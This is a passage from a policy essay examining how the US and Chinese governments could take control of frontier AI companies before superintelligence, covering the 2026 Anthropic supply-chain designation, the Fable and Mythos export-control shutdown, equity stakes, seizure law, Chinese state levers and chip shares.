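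Events in 2026 have mostly fitted their account. In spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* says that officials seemed to fear that the model would reach people who would misuse it, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers. The government influenced access to the model without owning any part of Anthropic.

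Another argument against the forecast is that Aschenbrenner's premises would also have predicted a Manhattan Project for electricity. Every tank and missile factory depends on electricity, and a country without it would lose any modern war. Yet private firms developed and spread much of it, and armies became customers. The same is true of steel and computing. Governments keep military secrets by controlling the last few steps of production. They restrict the plans for a stealth bomber, for example, but not the electricity used to build it. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the state controls nearly the whole process. If AI is a general input like electricity, the military can add its own secret data and tools to a commercial model and leave the rest of the industry alone.

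The comparison with electricity was stronger in 2024, when models needed a lot of extra software to do useful work. Electricity is only one input to a bomber, but a thief who copies a modern model's weights gets nearly the whole product. Mythos, for example, is a general-purpose model that is already good at hacking. The more a model can do without special adaptation, the fewer secret steps the military has to guard, and the more reason a government has to control the model itself.

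### Could a government run what it seized?

The limits on government power were tested in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer. According to the company's statement, reproduced in Zvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude*, officials believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

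The economist Tyler Cowen listed the constraints on the US government in *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*, on the blog Marginal Revolution. The government needs the AI companies to stay in business, sell their shares successfully and recruit foreigners, who make up a large part of their best staff. It also wants to use access to American models as a tool of foreign policy, which is impossible if no foreigner has access. A rule limiting access to American citizens would be hard to enforce, since a foreign government could pay an American to use the model. Meanwhile, China's models keep improving. Cowen also wrote that the government cannot nationalise these companies "and then proceed to run them effectively".

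He had made a similar case in March, in a column that TBPN Digest's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026) summarises. He argued that America would lose the technological race if it nationalised AI or slowed it down. He based this on what governments can organise, not on a general preference for markets.

Cowen guessed that the government would strengthen some of its own computer systems and then let the models return, perhaps with extra safeguards. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* that the government removed the export controls about two weeks later. This supports Cowen's view that the constraints are real. But a single order had still taken a leading company's best models off the market, so the constraints affected how long the government kept up its pressure more than its ability to apply pressure. Cowen expected such confrontations to recur and to weaken both sides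 each time.

The commentator Andrew Curran replied that automated research would remove the need for the companies' staff. Much of a laboratory's value is currently in tacit knowledge, which researchers never fully write down. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard gives this as one reason a takeover could damage the laboratory the government wanted. If hundreds of researchers resigned in protest, officials might be left with a finished model and no one able to train the next. Once AI systems can do the research, officials would mainly need the weights, the data centres and enough people to direct the work.

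Curran's reply answers the part of Cowen's argument about running the companies. It does less to answer the rest, since the government would still have to consider China, investors and foreign customers. The government would also stop depending on the companies' staff only at about the time when AI could begin to improve itself quickly, which is when the government would have the least time left to act. Before then, a takeover would still need the researchers' cooperation.

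### How much time a state has

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

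Suppose superintelligence is three years away at the earlier pace of research. At twice that pace, it is 18 months away, or less if the pace keeps rising. A state could not build a gigawatt data centre from scratch in that time, and the Pentagon spent three years on a failed attempt to buy cloud computing. But a single order stopped access to Fable. Faster research therefore reduces a government's chance of building superintelligence first much more than its chance of seizing it.

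The November estimate covers only well-specified tasks at Anthropic. Research also includes choosing problems and judging uncertain results, and an AI system that doubles the pace of well-specified work may speed these up much less. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning in METR (November 2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying its release could accelerate other developers.

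Company reports may not give officials enough warning either. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. If a government waited for a company to announce full automation, much of the acceleration might already have happened.

Many people inside the companies think time is short. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. They did not ask governments to take over the research. The signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Their letter, which Jack Clark reproduces, says the companies "believe they could be close" to fully automating AI research. The policy institute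 IFP summarises the letter more strongly, as claiming that they are close.

### The odds of a takeover in time

Forecasters disagree about where this leads, and they rarely give probabilities. Cheng and Katzke think full nationalisation is possible but not the most likely outcome. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, quoted in New Savanna (2026), saw one path leading to "nationalization in all but name" and another to companies taking over the government in practice, or at least to a partnership too important for either side to abandon.

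The chance of state control depends heavily on how long superintelligence takes to arrive. Let h be the chance that the government takes control in any one year, if it has not done so already, and let T be the number of years until superintelligence. The chance that the government stays out is 1−h for one year and (1−h)^T for all T years, so the chance of state control by the time superintelligence arrives is 1−(1−h)^T. The values below are illustrative, not estimates.

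| Yearly chance of a takeover (h) | Superintelligence in 2 years | Superintelligence in 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 41% |
| 30% | 51% | 83% |

With a 10% yearly chance, state control is unlikely if superintelligence is two years away and nearly as likely as not if it is five years away. People who agree about how governments behave can therefore disagree about the outcome because they expect technology to progress at different rates. The formula covers any kind of state control, including a late seizure, so the chance that a government directs the training from the start is lower.

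It also assumes that h stays the same each year, which is unlikely. More capable models have more military value and cause more incidents that alarm officials. As Curran suggested, automated research would also make it easier to do without the staff.

A financial crash could raise h even if AI capabilities did not advance. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes a takeover if investors turn against the two companies. Their failure would make them cheap, and the government might prefer owning them to letting their models and staff scatter.

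But h could also fall. Companies that earn hundreds of billions of dollars and support the rest of the economy can lobby against controls and threaten serious damage if officials disrupt their work. Near the end, a company with a strongly superhuman system might be able to resist officials openly.

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that AI passes through three stages before superintelligence, each lasting a year, and that the yearly chance that the government takes control is 5% in the first stage, 15% in the second and 40% in the third. The chance that it stays out through all three is 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.60, or about 48%, which leaves a 52% chance that it takes control before superintelligence. If research runs twice as fast, each stage lasts six months, officials have half as long to react, and the chance that they take control in time falls to about 30%. To get back to 52%, they would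 have to respond to each stage twice as quickly as before.

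## How could Washington take control of AI companies, and how far has it gone?

The chance of a takeover in a given year depends partly on what American law lets officials do at short notice. Congress has never passed a law for taking control of an AI company, so officials rely on laws written for other purposes, such as supplying armies, keeping sabotaged equipment out of military networks and stopping weapons technology from going abroad. In 2026 the government used procurement and export laws against Anthropic and threatened to use the Defense Production Act.

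### Compelling work under the Defense Production Act

Under this Act, a federal agency can place a "rated" order, which a company must accept and fill before its other orders. Wilfully disobeying is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The Pentagon places rated orders routinely, and in 2020 the first Trump administration used the Act to make General Motors build ventilators for Covid patients.

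An AI company could receive a rated order for computing time or access to a model, and its other customers would have to wait. It is much less clear whether the government could also demand a model without the company's usual restrictions. Some restrictions are only contract terms, such as a ban on using the model for mass surveillance. Others come from training, which makes the model refuse certain requests. Federal rules let a supplier reject a rated order for something it does not sell, so Anthropic could argue that a version of Claude retrained to obey any lawful order would be a new product. The government could reply that it wants the existing product on different terms. That argument is stronger for contract terms than for retraining, because retraining would require engineers to make something that does not yet exist.

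The president's power to allocate materials and facilities is also limited. Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without serious disruption. Advanced AI chips might qualify. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

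Another part of the Act lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used it in October 2023 to require companies to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, along with the steps they took to protect the resulting weights. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule for regular reporting. As far as is publicly known, the government has never used the Act to force an AI company to supply or change a model.

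Washington came close to using the Act in February 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a public statement that the Pentagon had threatened to use it to make the company drop its restrictions, and to declare the company a supply-chain risk. He called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger. The Pentagon made the declaration but did not use the Act.

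### Declaring a company a supply-chain risk

In federal procurement law, a supply-chain risk is the danger that someone will sabotage a product, add hidden functions to it or otherwise manipulate it to spy on government systems or disrupt them. An agency that finds such a risk can exclude the product from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Congress was mainly worried about foreign suppliers, such as the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, when it passed these laws.

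Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company loosened its terms for national security work but kept its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), directed officials to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree, but the company refused on 26 February.

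Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. This could have ruined Anthropic, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the Pentagon and also supply Anthropic with computing power or sell its models. Hegseth's formal determination on 3 March was narrower. It covered only the military's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

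The government argued in court that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's limits. Anthropic replied that it could not do this once a model was running on classified networks.

Because the department had relied on two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the results conflicted. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority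 that the department "had ample support" for its view of the risk. Anthropic disagreed and was considering further review (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). The exclusion under the 2018 law stands unless the full appeals court or the Supreme Court overturns the panel's decision.

CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves other contractors less certain of their legal position. CCIA has an interest in limiting the government's power over its members, but the worry is reasonable. A dispute over conditions that an American company put in a contract ended with a court accepting that the company's product was a security risk.

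The designation did little to control Anthropic, though. The company kept its restrictions, and the Pentagon lost access to one of the strongest families of models. The $200 million contract was also small for a company whose annual revenue had reached tens of billions of dollars by the summer. The department had more success finding other suppliers. In May, while the order to remove Claude was still in force, it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In June, Trump signed a national security memorandum directing agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their national security staff. With eight willing suppliers, the government has less need to compel an unwilling one, as long as none of the eight is far behind.

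### Testing models before release

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up testing in several steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
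3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", such as operators of power grids or banks.
5. The developer and the government may choose those partners together.

All of this is voluntary for developers. The order also omits much that would matter for superintelligence. Its threshold depends only on cyber skills, so a model that was exceptional at AI research but average at hacking might fall below it. The order also does not require companies to disclose models that they use internally and do not plan to release.

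The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, points to further gaps. Testing could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, if agencies define the covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the problems. The order provided no new funding. Keeping sensitive details about many companies' models together in federal systems would also create an attractive target for hackers.

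Agencies finished the detailed framework in August, but the White House still had not published it in September, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 29 September, AI executives signed an accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The same day, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). This explains the name of the Energy Department's "Super Intelligence" awards. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed strengthening the June order, arguing that the country should not have to take AI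 safety on faith.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. This reassured companies more than it should have, because it only prevents officials from citing that section as their authority. They could still require a licence under a different law, and did so ten days later.

### Export controls and the Fable shutdown

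The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require companies to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter, without a public rule or hearing. Commerce has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

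The rules also cover some transfers inside the United States. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign citizen in California, the law can treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group of organisations doing defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials about it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, spoke to Amodei by phone. Officials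 reportedly asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable, and the company declined.

The letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and required a licence for any foreign national to access either model. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationalities in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Commerce and Anthropic described the problem very differently. In its letter, Commerce cited a risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence, and did not mention the safeguards or cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the bypass as little more than asking Fable to read a particular program and fix any flaws in it. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly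 all new releases of leading models.

Anthropic later published a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the tests, every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller and older model. These results come from the company whose product was in dispute, but the government published no technical case of its own. Anthropic also says that testers at the Commerce Department's AI centre judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

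Officials had a reasonable concern. Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. The government had little experience judging such bypasses, so it could not easily tell a harmless one from the start of something worse, and waiting might have been dangerous if Anthropic was wrong. This concern justifies an urgent review more than a worldwide shutdown.

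The legal basis was also doubtful. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulation Commerce cited applies to military-intelligence users from particular countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. A deemed export also requires a "release" of technology. Fable's users get answers to their questions but never see the weights or the source code. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that potential access to a technology is not a release.

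Commerce's best argument is that a rival can distill a model by asking it an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from one to something like its source code. By analogy, the possibility of distillation would not make ordinary use of Fable a release.

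Commerce had a stronger legal case for restricting foreign employees who worked on the weights, because giving someone the weights probably counts as a release. This restriction matters most for who controls superintelligence because it can slow down the next model, whereas the restriction on customers cuts a company's income. AI companies rely heavily on foreign researchers, so the government could use this power to disrupt research without ordering a company to stop.

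A customer-side lawsuit challenged the directive on 23 June, but the dispute ended through negotiation. Anthropic trained an additional classifier, a small AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding and debugging more often. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew all the controls, and Fable returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick presented the decision as the result of a joint review that would support American leadership in AI.

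Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, notify officials quickly of serious bypasses, and set aside a large amount of its computing power for government testing and research. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic made the security commitments in exchange for the lifting of the controls. The law firm Spencer Fane aptly called the outcome a ceasefire in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), since Commerce lifted the restrictions on two models but kept the legal power it had claimed.

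Pre-release testing is therefore less voluntary than the June order suggests. A company can decline it, but officials have shown that they can take a model off the market within hours. A company that has shared its model in advance is less likely to surprise them. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a law with clear standards and a fair process.

### Buying a stake

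The Trump administration has bought stakes in several companies it considers strategically important. In August 2025 the government acquired almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants that Washington had already awarded but not yet paid. It took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A month earlier, the Pentagon had agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which mines rare-earth metals, and became its largest shareholder.

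US Steel shows how a government can get more control for less money. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought it in June 2025, the US government received a "golden share", which carries special rights but has almost no financial value. It lets the president veto decisions such as closing certain plants or moving the headquarters abroad. A golden share in an AI company might let the president stop it from selling its model weights or building a data centre overseas.

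No comparable arrangement with a leading AI company is publicly known. *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (Chen, 2026) described early discussions with OpenAI in June, before any terms were final. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported in July that OpenAI had discussed handing over a 5% stake, while officials were worried about misuse of advanced models and about whether ordinary Americans would share in the industry's wealth. It was unclear whether the other companies in Altman's proposal were willing to do the same. Altman, Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders have all suggested some kind of fund to pay Americans a dividend from AI, but they disagree about the details.

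Sanders's bill, which Congress has not passed, would set the public share at 50%. With ordinary voting shares, a holder of exactly half the votes can block any resolution that needs a majority, but cannot pass one alone. But a non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic can elect most of its directors. Half the shares in either company might therefore bring half the dividends but little say over training, unless the law also changed how the company chooses its board.

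### Seizing a company

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' presidents stayed on to run the mills for the government. The owners sued, and eight weeks later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled by six to three that Truman had no such power. No law authorised the seizure, and Congress had rejected a general power of this kind in 1947.

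Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case has become the standard test of presidential power. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. A president who seized an AI company on his own authority would probably fall into the second or third category. The Defense Production Act originally allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. Government lawyers would argue that superintelligence is an unprecedented emergency, and judges often defer to presidents on foreign threats, although the Court rejected Truman's emergency argument even in wartime.

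The draft law of 1948 still gives the president a narrow power to take possession of a manufacturer's plant if the manufacturer refuses a compulsory order for military goods. The provision applies to "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised for the armed forces, and lawyers could dispute whether model weights are either. A president who wanted to take over an AI company might still start with such an order, because a refusal would give him a statute to cite.

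Congress could remove most of these doubts by passing a law, but the government would still have to pay for what it took. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use "without just compensation", which normally means the market price. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under this clause, so the government would probably owe money even if it only copied a company's model weights. A company worth $1 trillion would cost about as much as a year of American military spending.

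The need to pay compensation would rarely delay a seizure, because owners can usually sue for payment only after the government has taken their property. A court case about the price might last for years while officials ran the company. The Constitution protects the staff more firmly than the shareholders, because the government cannot force researchers to keep working for the company.

Most American nationalisations in recent decades have been rescues. In the financial crisis of 2008, the government took nearly 80% of the insurer AIG in return for emergency loans and put the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac under federal control. Their boards agreed because the alternative was collapse, but a profitable AI company would not have that reason to agree.

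Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have asked Congress to consider nationalisation in advance. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit their most powerful models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A developer that released one without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to give Congress a plan for longer-term oversight, with options that include nationalisation if superintelligence seemed likely to arise. Congress has not passed this bill either, and it would not authorise a seizure. But officials would have a plan ready, which could save months in an emergency.

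### Building AI publicly

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the risks of economic ties with China, called for a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. It recommended long-term contracts and funding for AI developers, cloud providers and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act, so that suppliers would fill the programme's orders for chips or power equipment before almost everyone else's.

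The commission's proposal was closer to a publicly funded consortium than to the original Manhattan Project, despite its name. Companies would still have done most of the work, and the commission did not explain who would decide what to train or who would hold the model weights.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, has a different purpose. The Energy Department wants to use it to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The order told the department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into one platform, where researchers could train models for science and use AI agents to plan and run experiments. In February 2026 the department published 26 scientific and technical challenges, on subjects such as fusion power, new materials and nuclear energy, and in March it offered $293 million for research on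 them.

The department is also acquiring more computing power. In October 2025 it announced that Nvidia and Oracle would help build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Solstice would be enormous by the standards of public science, but it would have only about 1% of the computing power in Berg and Ho's hypothetical national project, since a Blackwell chip is roughly as powerful as two or three H100s.

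The Genesis Mission's private partners have promised $2.4 billion, about as much as OpenAI expects to spend on computing power in two and a half weeks. Those promises also make the government more dependent on the companies, because scientists who build their work around a company's model need the company to keep supplying it. The mission could still help a later state project. It is giving officials experience with large AI systems, and the national laboratories already have the secure sites and staff with security clearances that any secret project would need.

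### What Washington still does not control

The measures differ widely in how much control they would give the government. The table compares each one with the forms of state control described at the start, from ordinary regulation to a secret military programme.

| Measure | Publicly known use on AI companies | Closest form of state control |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Reporting rules from 2023 to 2025; a threat to Anthropic in 2026 | Regulation if used for reports; a compulsory defence contract if used for models |
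| Supply-chain-risk designation | Exclusion of Anthropic from Pentagon systems | Less control than a defence contract, because the military gives up its copy |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary framework, finished in August 2026 | Testing before release |
| Export controls | Took Fable and Mythos offline for 18 days | Regulation, with a power to block use |
| 5% stake | Talks with OpenAI | Part-ownership |
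| Sanders's 50% bill | Proposed | Part-ownership, or more if it changed who controls the board |
| Seizure | None | Full nationalisation |
| Manhattan-style programme | Recommended in 2024 | Consortium run for the state, if officials made the main decisions |
| Genesis Mission | Under way, with companies as suppliers | A state project in science, but not one to build superintelligence |

Nearly all the powers Washington has used let officials stop something, such as by canceling a contract, excluding a product or cutting off a model's users. These powers don't let officials choose what a company trains next. The companies also hold the model weights, apart from copies on classified systems, and decide which unreleased models their own researchers may use.

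Officials could use their power to stop an AI company's activities as a bargaining tool to direct them. In the Fable dispute, a small-scale example, Anthropic got its models back after adding safeguards and promising the government earlier access and computing power. A future administration could ask for more in return for lifting a similar order, such as a copy of the weights or a say over training. The company would find it hard to refuse if its income depended on the model, and the government could gain this influence without any transfer of shares.

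Courts might eventually reject such an order, but they work slowly. Even the Supreme Court's fast reversal of Truman's seizure took eight weeks. The appeals court ruled on Anthropic's designation more than six months after Hegseth made it, and the Fable controls ended before any court had ruled on their legality. Anthropic obeyed the directive imposing those controls within hours, even though it disagreed with the reasons and the legal basis was weak. If the last stage of AI development took only a few months, an unlawful order could decide who controlled the first superintelligence before judges ruled on the order.

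## Could China or another state get there first?

American officials have mostly used their powers to restrict what AI companies do. Chinese officials can also tell companies what to do, through channels they use every day. But China's best models still come from private companies, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), and all of them are short of advanced chips.

### How Beijing directs private developers

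The Communist Party's constitution says any workplace with three or more party members must form a party branch, and company law requires the employer to support it. In a private company the branch has no formal power over research, but it gives officials a regular way to tell managers what the party wants and to learn what the company is doing.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies and citizens to help the intelligence services when asked. Data and cybersecurity laws let regulators inspect a company's systems and halt parts of its business. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York, the Cyberspace Administration of China ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app. It fined the company $1.2 billion a year later. In September 2026 the same regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing users' requests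 to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA.

Since August 2023, companies have had to register most chatbots with this regulator before offering them to the public. They submit a security assessment, and under a 2024 technical standard, the model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. A company that trains a model only for its own use does not have to register it. America's voluntary testing scheme has a similar gap, so either government could miss an intelligence explosion that began with an unreleased model.

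In October 2026, Beijing also proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and computing clusters. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a few days later, DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a registration process for open release and overseas licensing. Under the proposal, foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, but companies would need to satisfy officials before sending the underlying technology abroad.

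The state also gains influence by investing. In January 2025 state investors set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), and several city governments have invested in Z.ai. Even a small stake can give the state a lot of power. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. Chinese AI companies also have less income of their own, which makes it harder for them to resist. The six leading ones earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

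Officials also restrict researchers' travel. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控* (吳, 2026) reports that by May 2026 top AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to leave the country. Rules that took effect on 15 September let the authorities stop anyone who might endanger China's industrial or technological security from leaving. Later that month officials began telling some executives that their spouses and children needed permission as well, even for short trips. InternetUA links these limits to the case of Manus, a start-up that Meta bought for $2 billion before Beijing made it undo the deal.

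Military procurement seems to be a weaker source of state influence over China's AI laboratories. Chinese military purchasing notices from 2025 mention DeepSeek's models, but these are open-weight, so the army does not need the company's help to use them. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that China's AI laboratories are deeply involved in its military industry, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency. Because China is secretive, this lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be in America.

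### The state laboratories

China has several well-funded public AI laboratories, and one of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was briefly among the world leaders. The science ministry and Beijing's city government backed its creation in 2018. In June 2021 the academy announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters (weights), ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. This comparison overstates Wu Dao's advantage, because the model used only some of its parameters on any given piece of text. Tang Jie, who led the project, had also co-founded Z.ai, a private company that went on to train stronger models than the academy did.

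Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and Huawei trained PanGu-α, a 200-billion-parameter model from 2021, on 2,048 Huawei chips. China Telecom, a state-owned company, announced in 2024 that it had trained a trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese chips. Both projects matter mainly as evidence that China can train large models without Nvidia chips. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state laboratory, built on a private company's research when it developed Intern-S1, a 2025 model for scientific work, from Alibaba's Qwen.

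The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is best known for Tong Tong, a simulated child that learns by acting in a virtual home. The institute does not follow the companies' method of training ever larger language models.

None of these laboratories is publicly known to have built a model as good as the best from China's private companies, let alone the best American ones. They could still supply a state project with secure sites, computing staff and researchers used to working for the government. Beijing would probably need the private companies for everything else.

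### What Beijing wants

Most of the public evidence suggests that China's leaders mainly want useful AI throughout the economy. Under their central policy, "AI Plus", the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target in August 2025 for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Cairo Review describes the policy as broad deployment in industry, public services and science rather than a single state weapons programme. The government is also pushing large state-owned companies to build data centres, and its latest five-year plan has the state buying computing services from suppliers.

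Beijing's conduct mostly fits this reading. It lets companies publish the weights of strong models, which would be odd if it expected a secret lead to be decisive. It also has not visibly pooled the country's scarce chips for a single training project.

Some evidence does point to Chinese interest in AGI and superintelligence. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, told officials to attach importance to developing AGI, though the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the company's ultimate goal in September 2025, and DeepSeek's founder has long said he is pursuing AGI. The government tolerates these ambitions and invests in the industry, but the companies' goals do not amount to a state programme.

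The controls of 2026 are more suggestive. In July officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, partly because of worries about American models such as Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Together with the travel limits, these talks suggest that the government considers the best models a strategic asset, though it might do the same if it only wanted to protect a valuable export industry.

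The evidence therefore better supports the view that Beijing is now focused on economic deployment. That focus is a weaker guide to what Beijing would do later, because the government can let companies pursue AGI at their own expense and take control when it looks close. The Cairo Review lists several conditions that might lead to harsher measures, such as a laboratory that resists guidance, a serious AI incident, a crisis over Taiwan, and heavy use of foreign computing power that Beijing cannot control. It gives particular weight to evidence that American laboratories had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms with other priorities. Beijing could soon see American progress in automated AI research as evidence of this kind.

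### The shortage of chips

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that about 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the total at just over 5% at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, which would add about three percentage points, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

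The table puts China's position in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same processing power on paper.

| Computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Berg and Ho's hypothetical American project | 27 million |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million |
| Google's chips, end of 2025 | 5 million |
| All chips in China, end of 2025, including smuggled ones | About 2 million |
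| Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, in Tennessee | About 1.2 million |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre, in Inner Mongolia | 81,000 |

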